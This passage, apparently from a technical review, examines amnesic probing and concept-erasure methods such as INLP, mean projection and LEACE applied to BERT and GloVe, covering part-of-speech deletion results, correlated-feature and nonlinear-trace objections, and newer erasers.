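The correlation rests on only six properties, so it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The test could therefore have detected only an almost perfect relationship. The narrower claim that a high probe score does not imply use doesn't depend on the correlation. Phrase starts alone support it, since probes detect them easily and removing them does not harm BERT's performance.

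The correlation is even harder to interpret because the number of deleted directions varies between properties. Ranking the six properties by their fall in accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the number of deleted directions, from dependency labels at the top to phrase ends at the bottom, so the fall may partly reflect how much INLP deleted. Subtracting the damage done by random deletion raises the correlation between probe accuracy and damage from near zero to about 0.58, which is still far from significant with six properties.

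### Which words BERT loses

If BERT uses part of speech, losing it should do the most damage in categories with few members, such as determiners and conjunctions, where the category narrows down the word the most. Elazar and colleagues broke down the masked result for coarse part of speech by category:

| Category of the hidden word | Points lost to INLP | Words right, intact | After INLP | After random deletion |
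|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 77.66 | 96.40 | 18.74 | 95.71 |
| Conjunction | 73.73 | 78.01 | 4.28 | 72.94 |
| Determiner | 65.66 | 82.29 | 16.64 | 83.53 |
| Pronoun | 37.06 | 70.29 | 33.23 | 61.93 |
| Adposition | 35.93 | 73.80 | 37.86 | 72.21 |
| Punctuation | 33.68 | 80.71 | 47.03 | 81.02 |
| Adverb | 16.14 | 39.84 | 23.71 | 34.11 |
| Adjective | 11.85 | 46.41 | 34.56 | 42.63 |
| Verb | 11.73 | 46.72 | 34.99 | 44.85 |
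| Noun | 8.65 | 42.91 | 34.26 | 38.94 |
| Numeral | 6.91 | 40.32 | 33.41 | 40.19 |

As expected, the categories with few members lose the most. Particles, such as the "to" in "to go", lose 78 points. Nouns lose under 9, and they lose 4 from random deletion alone.

After the deletion, BERT also makes the mistakes one would expect if it had lost information about part of speech. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, it predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". They then ran an automatic tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The deletion raised the number of nouns and verbs among these predictions from 200 to 3,982, or 31 percent.

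This is probably the most persuasive evidence in the paper. If INLP had simply made the representations worse in general, we would expect BERT's accuracy to fall most on words it already predicted poorly, such as nouns. Instead, BERT began to miss words it had almost always predicted correctly, and random deletion barely affected particles or determiners. But when a category contains only a few common words, a direction that identifies the category also greatly narrows down the word, so INLP may have produced the same pattern by deleting information about which word fits the gap as well as its part of speech.

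In a related experiment, they removed one distinction at a time, for example between determiners and everything else. They ran 60 rounds for each distinction, so the size of the deletion was always the same. Accuracy over all words was 56.98 percent before any deletion. It fell by 5.94 points when they removed the determiner distinction, 3.86 for punctuation and 3.58 for adpositions, but only 1.19 for nouns and 1.03 for adjectives. Random deletions lowered it by up to 0.92 points. The ranking depends partly on how common each category is. Removing the particle distinction lowered overall accuracy by just 1.72 points, although accuracy on particles had fallen the most in the breakdown by category.

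### Where in BERT the property matters

To find out which layers depend on a property, Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on each layer's output separately. They projected that output, let the remaining layers process the result as usual, and measured how many more words BERT got wrong than after a random deletion at the same layer.

With the word visible, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, with a drop of 40.99 points. A probe can find the property at every layer with more than 80 percent accuracy, so probing alone would not have singled out layer 11. Removing named-entity information also did the most damage there, with a drop of 31.09 points. For every property tested, there were layers where removing it improved BERT's predictions.

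With the word hidden, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes can predict it accurately only towards the last layers. Removing named-entity information did the most damage at layer 4. Removing phrase starts had the largest effect at layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends at layer 6, which fits the suggestion that BERT stops using phrase boundaries before the last layer.

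Elazar and colleagues contrast these results with a popular account of BERT as a pipeline. Older language software processed a sentence in stages, first tagging parts of speech, then working out the grammar, then the meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found a similar order in BERT's layers. They gave probes access to all the layers and checked which layers the probes weighted most heavily. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each added layer improved the probe's performance.

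On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependency labels, roles in an event (who did what to whom), and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. A probe could already predict 89 percent of part-of-speech tags from BERT's starting word vectors, before any layer had mixed in context. Tenney and colleagues mainly studied the larger, 24-layer version of BERT but found the same general order in BERT-base.

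The amnesic results for visible words agree with this account for named entities, which matter most in the late layers. They disagree with it for part of speech, which probes find early but which hurts most when removed in the late layers. Elazar and colleagues argue that their method shows which layers are responsible for processing a property, while Tenney and colleagues show only where it is easy to extract. Tenney and colleagues had themselves warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

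But the damage may peak at layer 11 because few layers remain to make up for the loss, rather than because layer 11 does the processing. After a deletion at layer 3, nine more layers can compensate, and later layers do often recover part of speech, whereas only one layer remains after a deletion at layer 11. Damage would then tend to grow towards the end even if BERT relied on part of speech throughout. The position of the peak seems fairly reliable, since the rerun in *LEACE*, with a gentler eraser, also showed the largest drop at layer 11.

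Later work has also weakened the pipeline account. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the probing evidence and found no conclusive support for a neat separation of BERT's layers. Using a probe that also accounted for a token's position, the stage of training and the random seed, they found stronger regularities than those between layers. The conflict over part of speech may therefore be as much evidence against the pipeline account as for amnesic probing.

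### The cautions in the paper

Elazar and colleagues warn that INLP removes only what linear classifiers can find, so nonlinear traces of the property may survive. They present INLP as a first approximation and expect others to replace it once methods for removing nonlinear information exist.

They also warn that INLP's classifiers may rely on any feature that happens to correlate with the labels, and that INLP removes these features too. The removed information therefore only approximates an abstract property like part of speech, and they urge caution in reading the results causally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, raises the same concern. It still describes amnesic probing as a test of whether information is causally relevant to a model's behaviour, but warns that erasure may leave some of the property behind or affect other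 concepts, and that either would confound the causal claims.

Finally, they advise against ranking the properties by how much accuracy falls when each is removed. INLP deletes 738 directions for dependency labels and 264 for coarse part of speech, so a larger fall after removing dependency labels does not show that they matter more to BERT. For similar reasons, they warn against comparing the sizes of the layer effects between the masked and non-masked settings.

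## The objection that the projection removes more than the property

INLP can remove too much for two reasons. First, a probe trained to predict part of speech may also rely on features that are only correlated with it, and INLP removes whatever the probe relies on. Second, INLP may run for more rounds than it needs, and the extra rounds remove directions that have little to do with part of speech. A better erasure method can avoid the extra rounds, but it can do much less to preserve features that are correlated with the property.

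### Correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a correlated feature even when doing so cannot make it more accurate. Researchers already expected a probe to use such a feature when it improved accuracy.

Their running example is a classifier that predicts people's professions, and the property to remove is gender. Each representation **z** consists of two blocks. The block **z**ₚ holds the features that change if the person's gender changes, and **z**ₘ holds the features for the main task, profession. The proof makes three assumptions:

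1. The two blocks are separate, so no number in the representation depends on both gender and profession.
2. The gender features alone allow a linear probe to classify every training example correctly.
3. Among the training examples closest to the boundary of the best gender-only probe, the profession features also separate men from women.

The probe could therefore classify every example correctly without the profession features. But training also maximises the probe's margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest example, as SVM training does when the classes are separable.

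To see why this matters, suppose each block is a single number, and the training set contains four people:

| Person | Gender value | Profession value |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Woman B | 3 | −0.5 |
| Man A | −1 | −0.5 |
| Man B | −3 | 0.5 |

A probe that checks only whether the gender value is positive classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that computes twice the gender value plus the profession value also classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1.12. The margin depends only on the people closest to the boundary, and the closest woman has a higher profession value than the closest man. The probe with the larger margin therefore uses profession, even though the average profession value is 0 for both men and women.

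The general proof builds a tilted probe of this kind. Let **w** be the weights of the best gender-only probe, scaled so that the closest examples score 1 on the correct side. For a number α slightly below 1, the new probe computes

α(**w** · **z**ₚ) + ‖**w**‖√(1 − α²)(**e** · **z**ₘ)

where ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w**, and **e** is a direction of length 1 along which the profession features of the closest examples fall on the correct side. The new weights are exactly as long as the old ones, so a higher score means a greater distance from the boundary. With α = 0.99, the closest people in the example lose 0.01 from the first term and gain 0.07 from the second, which raises their score to 1.06. As α approaches 1, the loss shrinks faster than the gain, so some α always works. Examples further away started with scores above 1 and can afford to lose a little. The margin has grown, so the probe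 with the largest possible margin must give the profession features some weight.

INLP then deletes the tilted direction. In the four-person example, each profession value becomes 0.8 times its old value minus 0.4 times the gender value. Take two new people who both have a profession value of 0.5, but gender values of 2 and −2. Their new profession values are −0.4 and 1.2. A classifier that uses the sign of this value put them in the same profession before the deletion, but now puts them in different ones because their gender values differ.

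Kumar and colleagues call this mixing, and they prove that later rounds can't undo it, because a projection has no inverse. They also prove that each round in a new direction shortens the representations, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero. That is true of any series of projections, and a stopping rule is supposed to end the rounds before that happens. But in the four-person example, the remaining direction still separates Woman B from Man B, so INLP deletes it too and nothing is left.

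The second assumption doesn't hold for BERT, since linear probes for part of speech make some mistakes. This probably makes the problem worse, because correlated features can then improve the probe's accuracy as well as its margin.

### Tests on classifiers that ignore the property

Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments that did not depend on these assumptions. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the property, such as tweets by people of one gender, so that the property could not help them predict the label. Then they froze each classifier and ran INLP on its representations. Removing a property that a classifier does not use should not affect its accuracy.

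Three of the tasks used representations from RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. The fourth used artificial data and represented each sentence by the sum of its GloVe vectors. For each task, they varied how often the property's label agreed with the task's label in the data given to INLP, from 50 percent (unrelated) upwards. The last column below gives the result when the two labels were correlated.

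| Task | Property removed | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain a number word? (artificial data) | Length of the sentence | 50% (chance) |
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Presence of words like "no" and "never" | Chance |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60% |

On the artificial data, accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. When the labels agreed 80 percent of the time, accuracy began to fall in the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percent, more than before INLP. So stopping when accuracy first fell would have left a classifier that relied on length more than the original did.

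Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers used the property. They are right if a fall in accuracy is the only evidence, but Elazar and colleagues also used two controls. The random-direction control would probably not have prevented the mistake, since deleting a few dozen random directions out of several hundred usually does little harm. The gold-label control might have prevented it. If the task and property labels agree 80 percent of the time and INLP has destroyed the task features, restoring the property's label brings accuracy back to only about 80 percent. But if the labels almost always agree, accuracy recovers almost completely and this control fails too.

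One could also object that such classifiers are unusual. By the same proof, a classifier trained on correlated data will tend to use the property even if it could do its task perfectly without it, so amnesic probing would often give the right answer for an ordinary classifier. But if the test gives the same answer for classifiers that ignore the property, that answer is weak evidence that a classifier uses it.

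Correlation can't explain all of the damage. On the artificial data, accuracy eventually fell to 50 percent even when sentence length and number words were unrelated. Kumar and colleagues ran INLP for 20 rounds on this data, and the later rounds probably removed the task features even without a correlation.

### Surplus rounds

A probe can find a direction that separates its training words even after INLP has removed the property. Suppose INLP has removed gender from GloVe's vectors of 300 numbers, and that those numbers are independent and have equal variance. The averages of 7,500 male and 7,500 female words will still differ by chance, by about √(2 × 300/7,500) = 0.28 standard deviations. A probe can use this difference to classify about 56 percent of its training words correctly, but it will do no better than chance on new words. If the experimenter has fixed the number of rounds in advance,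 INLP will remove this direction and then continue removing others that also arise by chance.

When a property has many labels, a single round can also remove more directions than necessary. If the remaining information concerned just one of the 41 dependency labels, another round could still remove 41 directions.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested the effect of surplus INLP rounds by comparing 35 rounds on GloVe with mean projection, which removes only the direction between the male and female averages. Mean projection reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender to chance in one step, while INLP took 14 rounds. After that, a linear probe could find no gender information for the other 21 rounds to remove.

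They first checked how many of each word's three nearest neighbours changed after projection. For 40 randomly chosen words, INLP replaced 43 of the 120 neighbours, while mean projection replaced 8. For 22 given names, INLP replaced 56 of 66 and mean projection replaced 24. Some change is reasonable for names, because their neighbours should depend less on gender after the projection. Mean projection often replaced names with other names, some of the opposite gender, whereas 46 of the neighbours INLP introduced were not regularly spelled names.

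They also measured how well the similarities between vectors agreed with human ratings on four lists of word pairs. The figures are correlations:

| List of word pairs | Original | Mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WordSim-353, similarity | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.698 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.728 |

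Mean projection barely changed the correlations, while INLP raised all four. Gender is unlikely to explain the SimLex gain, because only 62 of the 999 pairs contain an explicitly gendered word. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 random projections, the SimLex correlation rose to 0.478 on average, almost as high as with INLP. Their random draw favored the directions along which the vectors vary most.

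The same happened on tests of stereotyped associations, where a score near zero means little bias. INLP's scores fell to the level that mean projection reached within two to four rounds, then rose, and dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25. On one test the score went from positive to −0.310, a bias in the opposite direction. By that time a linear probe had been unable to detect gender for several rounds.

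Haghighatkhah and colleagues conclude that most of INLP's side effects appeared after it had achieved linear guarding. The SimLex gain began slightly earlier and did no harm in itself. An experimenter using amnesic probing could wrongly attribute such side effects to the loss of gender.

Elazar and colleagues' stopping rule prevents the most wasteful rounds, but it doesn't keep INLP from taking several rounds to do what one deletion could have done, as in the two-feature example.

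### What else BERT loses along with part of speech

Comparing INLP with a single projection also gives an estimate of how much of the damage to BERT comes from surplus deletions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Probing Word Syntactic Representations in the Brain by a Feature Elimination Method* because they needed to remove properties precisely for a study of the brain. They used brain scans of 19 people listening to stories, and predicted the activity at each point in the brain from BERT's representations of the words. If removing part of speech made the predictions for a point significantly worse, they inferred that this point helps represent part of speech. The reasoning is the same as in amnesic probing, with brain activity in place of BERT's word predictions.

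Their eraser, a variant of mean projection, deletes the directions of the class averages in one step. They applied it and INLP to BERT's seventh layer, and then trained new linear probes for the properties they had meant to keep. One of these was the semantic role, such as who did something and to whom. The table gives the accuracy of the new probes in percent:

| Property removed | Property probed | Before | After INLP | After one projection |
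|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Named entity | 78.89 | 48.00 | 77.45 |
| Part of speech | Semantic role | 78.04 | 66.89 | 72.80 |
| Part of speech | Dependency label | 93.21 | 84.72 | 86.53 |
| Semantic role | Part of speech | 97.89 | 70.93 | 96.86 |
| Semantic role | Dependency label | 93.21 | 72.13 | 88.11 |
| Dependency label | Part of speech | 97.89 | 57.22 | 76.33 |
| Dependency label | Named entity | 78.89 | 37.45 | 63.10 |

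When INLP removed part of speech, the named-entity probe lost 31 points. It lost only 1 point with the single projection, so nearly all of that damage was avoidable. When INLP removed dependency labels, the part-of-speech probe lost 41 points, but it still lost 22 with the single projection. Removing part of speech lowered the dependency-label probe's score by 8 points with INLP and 7 with the single projection.

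The single projection removed part-of-speech information slightly less thoroughly than INLP. A part-of-speech probe had 21.76 percent accuracy after the single projection and 16.55 percent after INLP, compared with 11.77 percent for always guessing the most common tag. This difference is too small to explain the gap for named entities.

Zhang and colleagues consider some of this damage inevitable because the properties are correlated. Most names are nouns, for example, so removing part of speech will disturb information about names. The effect may differ in the other direction, since a noun can belong to any category of name or to none. Removing named-entity labels had little effect on the other three properties.

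The same correlation makes the brain results harder to interpret. Several regions, including the angular gyrus, appeared to represent more than one of the properties. This may be partly because removing dependency labels also removes a good deal of information about part of speech. Zhang and colleagues hoped their significance tests would reduce the problem, but such a test can only show that a loss is unlikely to be due to chance, not which of the removed properties caused it.

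### How far the representations move

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the total change to BERT's final representations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. These are their averages between the original and edited representations in the non-masked setting:

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
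|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| As many random directions as INLP | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Mean projection | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| LEACE | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

For a projection like INLP's, the cosine is the fraction of the vector's length that remains. Squaring it gives the fraction of the squared length, which is roughly 10 percent for dependency labels, 14 percent for fine part of speech and 64 percent for coarse part of speech. LEACE hides the same properties from a linear probe almost as thoroughly and leaves the representations pointing in nearly the same direction, so the properties do not seem to take up enough of the representation to justify INLP's low figures. In the masked setting, the gap between INLP and LEACE is smaller but still large for dependency labels (0.50 against 0.89) and fine part of speech (0.47 against 0.86).

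However, cosine similarity is a poor guide to which information a projection has removed. For coarse part of speech, INLP moved the representations barely further than random deletion did. The random figure matches the geometry, since removing 240 of 768 directions should leave √(528/768) = 0.83 of the length. Yet INLP damaged word prediction much more than random deletion did, both in 2021 and in this rerun. So the large movement for dependency labels and fine part of speech is a reason to distrust those results, but the movement for coarse part of speech does not by itself explain the damage.

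### What restoring the labels shows

The best defence of the 2021 results is that, when the word was visible, restoring the labels repaired nearly all of the damage for coarse and fine part of speech and about three-quarters of it for dependency labels. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated this control with INLP and got 96.56 percent for coarse part of speech, 92.23 percent for fine and 87.06 percent for dependency labels.

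The label "determiner" doesn't distinguish "the" from "a", so restoring it could not have brought accuracy back to 97 percent if INLP had erased the differences between individual determiners. For coarse part of speech, then, most of the information that separates words within a category must have survived INLP.

But the control also retrains the output layer, which may let it use information that the original layer could not. Some of the damage may therefore have come from changes in how other information was encoded, as with the mixed profession values, and not from the loss of part of speech.

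Elazar and colleagues also point out that BERT may not represent a property separately from its correlates. Haghighatkhah and colleagues mention a similar case in languages with grammatical gender, where words for women are nearly always grammatically feminine, so a projection that removes the social meaning of gender will probably remove grammatical gender as well. The projection does not seem to be at fault in such cases, but the conclusion should be only that the model uses the property or something correlated with it.

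### What a better eraser can and cannot cure

A better erasure method can avoid the extra rounds of projection. Mean projection, which uses a single projection based on class averages, removed gender from GloVe as thoroughly as 14 rounds of INLP and kept most of BERT's named-entity information. It would also have worked in the four-person example, where men and women had the same average profession value and the direction was tilted only because the probe favored a wide margin. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every erasure method that relies on a probe will fail as INLP does, but mean projection and LEACE don't need a probe.

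Suppose profession is really correlated with gender. Its value is always 1 or −1, and the sign agrees with gender for 80 percent of people, so the average is 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. If an eraser deleted every gender feature and nothing else, a probe could still predict gender from profession with 80 percent accuracy. Kumar and colleagues observed this limit when they trained a network against an adversary. The adversary's accuracy stopped falling at about the rate at which the two labels agreed. Linear guardedness requires the averages for women and men to be equal, so any eraser that achieves it must also change the profession value.

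Changing the data can help even when a different erasure method would not. Kumar and colleagues suggest using pairs of texts that differ only in the property. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar by training each gender classifier on biographies from a single profession, which kept profession constant.

This is much harder in amnesic probing, because the task is to predict the word itself, and the word usually determines its part of speech. An experimenter can't collect examples of "the" as a noun, a verb and a determiner. Words like "line" and "run" can be either nouns or verbs, so an eraser could learn that distinction from examples of the same word. But it would learn little from them about determiners, conjunctions and particles, where the damage was greatest in the 2021 experiments.

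## The objection that the projection leaves traces of the property

When INLP leaves part of a property behind, BERT can go on using what is left, so it seems to rely on the property less than it does. Deleting too much causes the opposite error. The objection about traces applies most strongly to the 2021 finding that BERT's last layer does not use phrase boundaries, because that finding rests on removal causing almost no damage. Traces also change how to interpret the damage from removing part of speech.

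### Information that linear classifiers miss

Suppose a toy model has four representations. Class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have the same mean, (0, 0), so by the condition in *LEACE*, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. But the product *x*₁*x*₂ is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B, so a classifier that can multiply the two coordinates makes no mistakes.

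A linear classifier learns nothing here. Any score **w** · **x** + *b* averages *b* over the two points in A, and likewise over the two points in B. A convex loss curve never bends downwards, so the average loss at two different scores is at least the loss at their average. Giving the two points in a class different scores therefore can't reduce the loss for that class. A linear classifier can't do better than ignoring both numbers, so INLP would stop without deleting anything.

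Even so, a linear rule can get three of the four points right. Assigning a point to A whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 1 classifies (1, 1) and both points in B correctly and misses only (−1, −1). That is 75 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for a constant guess. Training doesn't find this rule because the one mistake adds so much to the loss. With the score *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 and the usual logistic loss, each correct point has a loss of 0.31 and the wrong one has a loss of 3.05. The average is 1.00, while predicting 50 percent for every point gives an average of only 0.69.

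Guardedness measured by loss is therefore a different guarantee from guardedness measured by accuracy. The four points pass the loss test but fail the accuracy test that Ravfogel and colleagues set when they introduced INLP. INLP would not detect the failure, because it only checks the accuracy of classifiers it has trained with a convex loss.

A projection that nearly passes the loss test can leave even more of the property behind. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier always assigns the correct one of two labels a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 51 percent, the loss is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 of a constant guess, yet the classifier is right every time.

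Nonlinear traces are easy to find in real word vectors. In the original tests on GloVe, a small neural network could still detect gender after INLP. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) repeated the test with a nonlinear SVM, which recovered gender with 94.42 percent accuracy.

Such traces are almost unavoidable for part of speech. As long as the edited representations of "the" and "run" differ, a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn that one belongs to a determiner and the other usually to a verb. These traces matter only if BERT itself can use information in this form.

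### Leaks through the output layer

Elazar and colleagues mostly deleted properties after BERT's last layer, where no single word's score can reveal a property that linear probes can't detect. But BERT predicts the word with the highest score, and picking the highest of several scores is not a linear operation. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell call this a key flaw in the argument that a linear output layer can't recover the deleted information. They trace that argument to the INLP and amnesic probing papers, both of which Ravfogel and Goldberg co-wrote.

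Suppose the output layer has four words, with weights equal to the four points (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). For the representation (1, 1), their scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the model predicts the first word. Each of the other points also selects the word whose weights match it. If the first and third words are nouns and the other two are verbs, the predicted word always reveals the part of speech, although a linear probe does not detect it.

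The leak is limited when there are only two possible outputs, because the output is then a linear guess at the property and can't do better than the best linear probe. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell derive a bound from this for a property that splits the data in half. If no linear classifier beats chance by more than one percentage point, the share of items that get a particular output can differ between the halves by at most two points.

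This protection does not hold with more outputs. A linear classifier with several classes divides the space into one region per class. If the property is constant within each region, as in the four-point example, the output can reveal it almost completely.

To test this on real data, they took BERT's representations of biographies and removed gender with RLACE, a later method for linear erasure. They then trained a linear classifier to sort the biographies into arbitrary groups so that a second classifier could predict gender as well as possible from the group alone. Four to eight groups were enough to recover almost all the information about gender.

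But they designed those groups to leak. When they instead trained ordinary classifiers to tell two professions apart, the predictions leaked very little. The theorem and the experiment show that a linear output layer can reveal a linearly erased property, but whether BERT's output layer does is still unknown.

The 2021 figures suggest that INLP leaves traces of part of speech. If BERT's predictions were independent of the true part of speech after INLP, it would predict nouns equally often for determiners, verbs and real nouns. Its predictions would then fall in the right category at most 31.76 percent of the time, which is how often the most common category occurs. The same limit would apply to how many words it got exactly right, apart from words like "line" that belong to more than one category. But BERT still got 61.92 percent of visible words right after INLP.

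With hidden words, overall accuracy fell to 33.28 percent, close to this limit, but the accuracies by category show that the predictions still depended on part of speech. If BERT predicted each part of speech in the same proportion whatever the true category, its accuracy in each category could not exceed that category's share of the predictions, and the accuracies would add up to about 100 percent at most. For the eleven categories that Elazar and colleagues report in full, they add up to 319 percent.

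INLP had stopped because a linear probe could do at most one point better than guessing. BERT's output layer must therefore have had access to part-of-speech information that the probe could not extract. The finding that INLP did much more damage than random deletion still stands, but the damage comes from losing only the linearly readable part of the information.

### Recovery in later layers

BERT's layers can make more use of nonlinear traces than the output layer can, because they compute nonlinear functions. In the four-point example, a layer that computed something like *x*₁*x*₂ would let a linear probe recover the class again.

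Elazar and colleagues tested whether this happens. They removed a property from one layer's output, ran the remaining layers of BERT on the result, and trained a new linear probe on each later layer. They did this for coarse part of speech, named entities and both phrase boundaries. They left out fine part of speech and dependency labels because removing these would have required deleting too many directions.

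When the word was visible, later layers recovered most of the information about part of speech if it was deleted in the first seven layers. The new probes were 5.72 to 12.69 points less accurate than probes on the same layers of unedited BERT. After deletions in higher layers, they were 16.57 to 46.39 points less accurate. The other three properties were also harder to recover when they were deleted in later layers.

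One likely reason is that the edited representation still distinguishes many individual words. A few more layers can then recover the fact that "the" is a determiner, much as a nonlinear probe would. Elazar and colleagues also left BERT's special start and end tokens unedited, so later layers may have got a little information from those.

When the word was hidden, the pattern for part of speech reversed. Later layers recovered much less of this information after deletions in BERT's lower layers than after deletions in its upper layers. After a deletion at layer 2, probes on the remaining layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1 percent accuracy, not far above the 31.76 percent from always guessing the most common tag.

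When a word is hidden, BERT can't use the word's identity to look up its part of speech, which may explain the poor recovery after layer 2 but doesn't explain why recovery was better at higher layers. The other properties followed no common pattern in this setting either. Compared with deletions in the middle layers, named entities were harder to recover after early deletions, phrase starts after late ones, and phrase ends after both. Elazar and colleagues say further research is needed to understand these differences.

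They also found that removing a property from one layer sometimes made it easier to detect in a later layer. They connect this with their warning about correlated features.

For visible words, recovery on this scale makes it more likely that the damage peaked at layer 11 simply because BERT had so few layers left to repair it.

### Linear traces that a probe can overlook

Some linear traces remain because Elazar and colleagues stop projecting once a linear classifier is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. That margin is small for coarse part of speech. But in named-entity labelling, most words share one label, so a classifier that gains one point could be recognising about 7 percent of the words that belong to names.

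A probe can also perform at chance on the whole dataset but succeed on part of it, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their gender classifiers on a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that such traces are often unavoidable.

To illustrate the argument, suppose 80 percent of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20 percent are surgeons, and the percentages are reversed for men. A linear score for profession that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons then averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so it also carries information about gender.

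Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. If the score is to keep separating nurses from surgeons by 1 within each gender, the eraser has to lower every woman's score by 0.6 relative to the men's:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Men | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Over the whole dataset, the score no longer differs between women and men. But it differs by 0.6 among nurses and also among surgeons, so anyone who knows a person's profession can use the score to guess their gender. He and colleagues prove more generally that if an eraser removes one of two associated binary labels from the whole dataset, either the other label also becomes linearly undetectable or the erased one remains linearly detectable within at least one group.

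They tested this on vectors that an image model had produced from 19,237 chest X-rays. The label to keep was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the label to remove was whether the X-ray showed a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without.

The detection score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, so 0.5 means guessing. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. But on new images, within the groups with and without a collapsed lung, a linear classifier scored 0.606, down from 0.822 before the erasure. When the classifier could also be a neural network, the score was 0.771, down from 0.870.

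Some of the linear residue arose because LEACE was less accurate on new images. When LEACE was fitted on the same images being classified, to exclude this effect, the linear classifier still scored 0.564 in one group and 0.530 in the other. A version of LEACE that removes the differences within each group lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483.

These results are for images and LEACE, but the proof applies to any eraser that equalises the averages over the whole dataset. For example, most names are nouns, so if an eraser removes the distinction between nouns and other words but leaves names linearly detectable, the distinction must survive among names, among the remaining words, or both. That probably happened in the brain study by Zhang and colleagues, whose single projection removed most of the information about part of speech but hardly affected the detection of names.

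BERT's output layer applies the same weights to every word, so it can't use a different rule for names. Its earlier layers can, because they are nonlinear and can process the same direction differently depending on what else the representation contains.

### Erasers for nonlinear traces

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at a nonlinear eraser. A kernel is a function that compares two vectors as if it had first expanded each into a longer list of features. One simple kernel expands the pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) into six features, including the squares and the product *x*₁*x*₂. A linear eraser that works on this longer list can delete the product, which removes the difference between A and B in the four-point example.

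The edited list must then be converted back into an ordinary representation, which is not always possible. For example, no representation has *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1 and a product of 0. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues trained a neural network to find a representation whose list is close to the edited one.

They used the method to remove gender from GloVe and BERT representations. After ordinary linear erasure, a kernel classifier recovered gender more than 99 percent of the time. Their kernel eraser protected against a classifier that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. They concluded that nonlinear erasure was an open problem.

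Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why the protection does not transfer. Deleting a direction from the longer list of features only stops classifiers that are linear in those features. A classifier that combines them nonlinearly can still detect the property, which was also the problem with the original, shorter list.

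Iskander and colleagues took a different approach. They train a neural network to give each representation **h** a score *f*(**h**), positive for one class and negative for the other, and then move the representation towards the boundary where the score is zero:

**h**′ = **h** − *f*(**h**) ∇*f*(**h**) / ‖∇*f*(**h**)‖²

Here ∇*f*(**h**) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. If *f* is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the formula becomes INLP's projection. A nonlinear *f* moves each representation along its own gradient. They then train a new network on the result and repeat.

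The formula treats the boundary as straight near **h**, so one step may not reach it. With *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, the point (1, 1) has a score of 1 and a gradient of (1, 1), so it moves to (0.5, 0.5). The other three points also move halfway to the centre. The product still separates the classes perfectly, and each further round with the same *f* only halves the distances again.

On GloVe, this gradient-based method left much less gender information than the others, but still a good deal. The table gives the accuracy of newly trained classifiers in percent, where guessing would give about 50:

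| Eraser | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| INLP | 55.03 | 94.42 |
| RLACE | 53.80 | 92.53 |
| Kernel eraser | 60.01 | 96.20 |
| Gradient-based projection | 56.56 | 69.89 |

The side effects were small on the one reported test of word meaning. The correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 fell from 0.400 to 0.387, about the same as for INLP in the same comparison.

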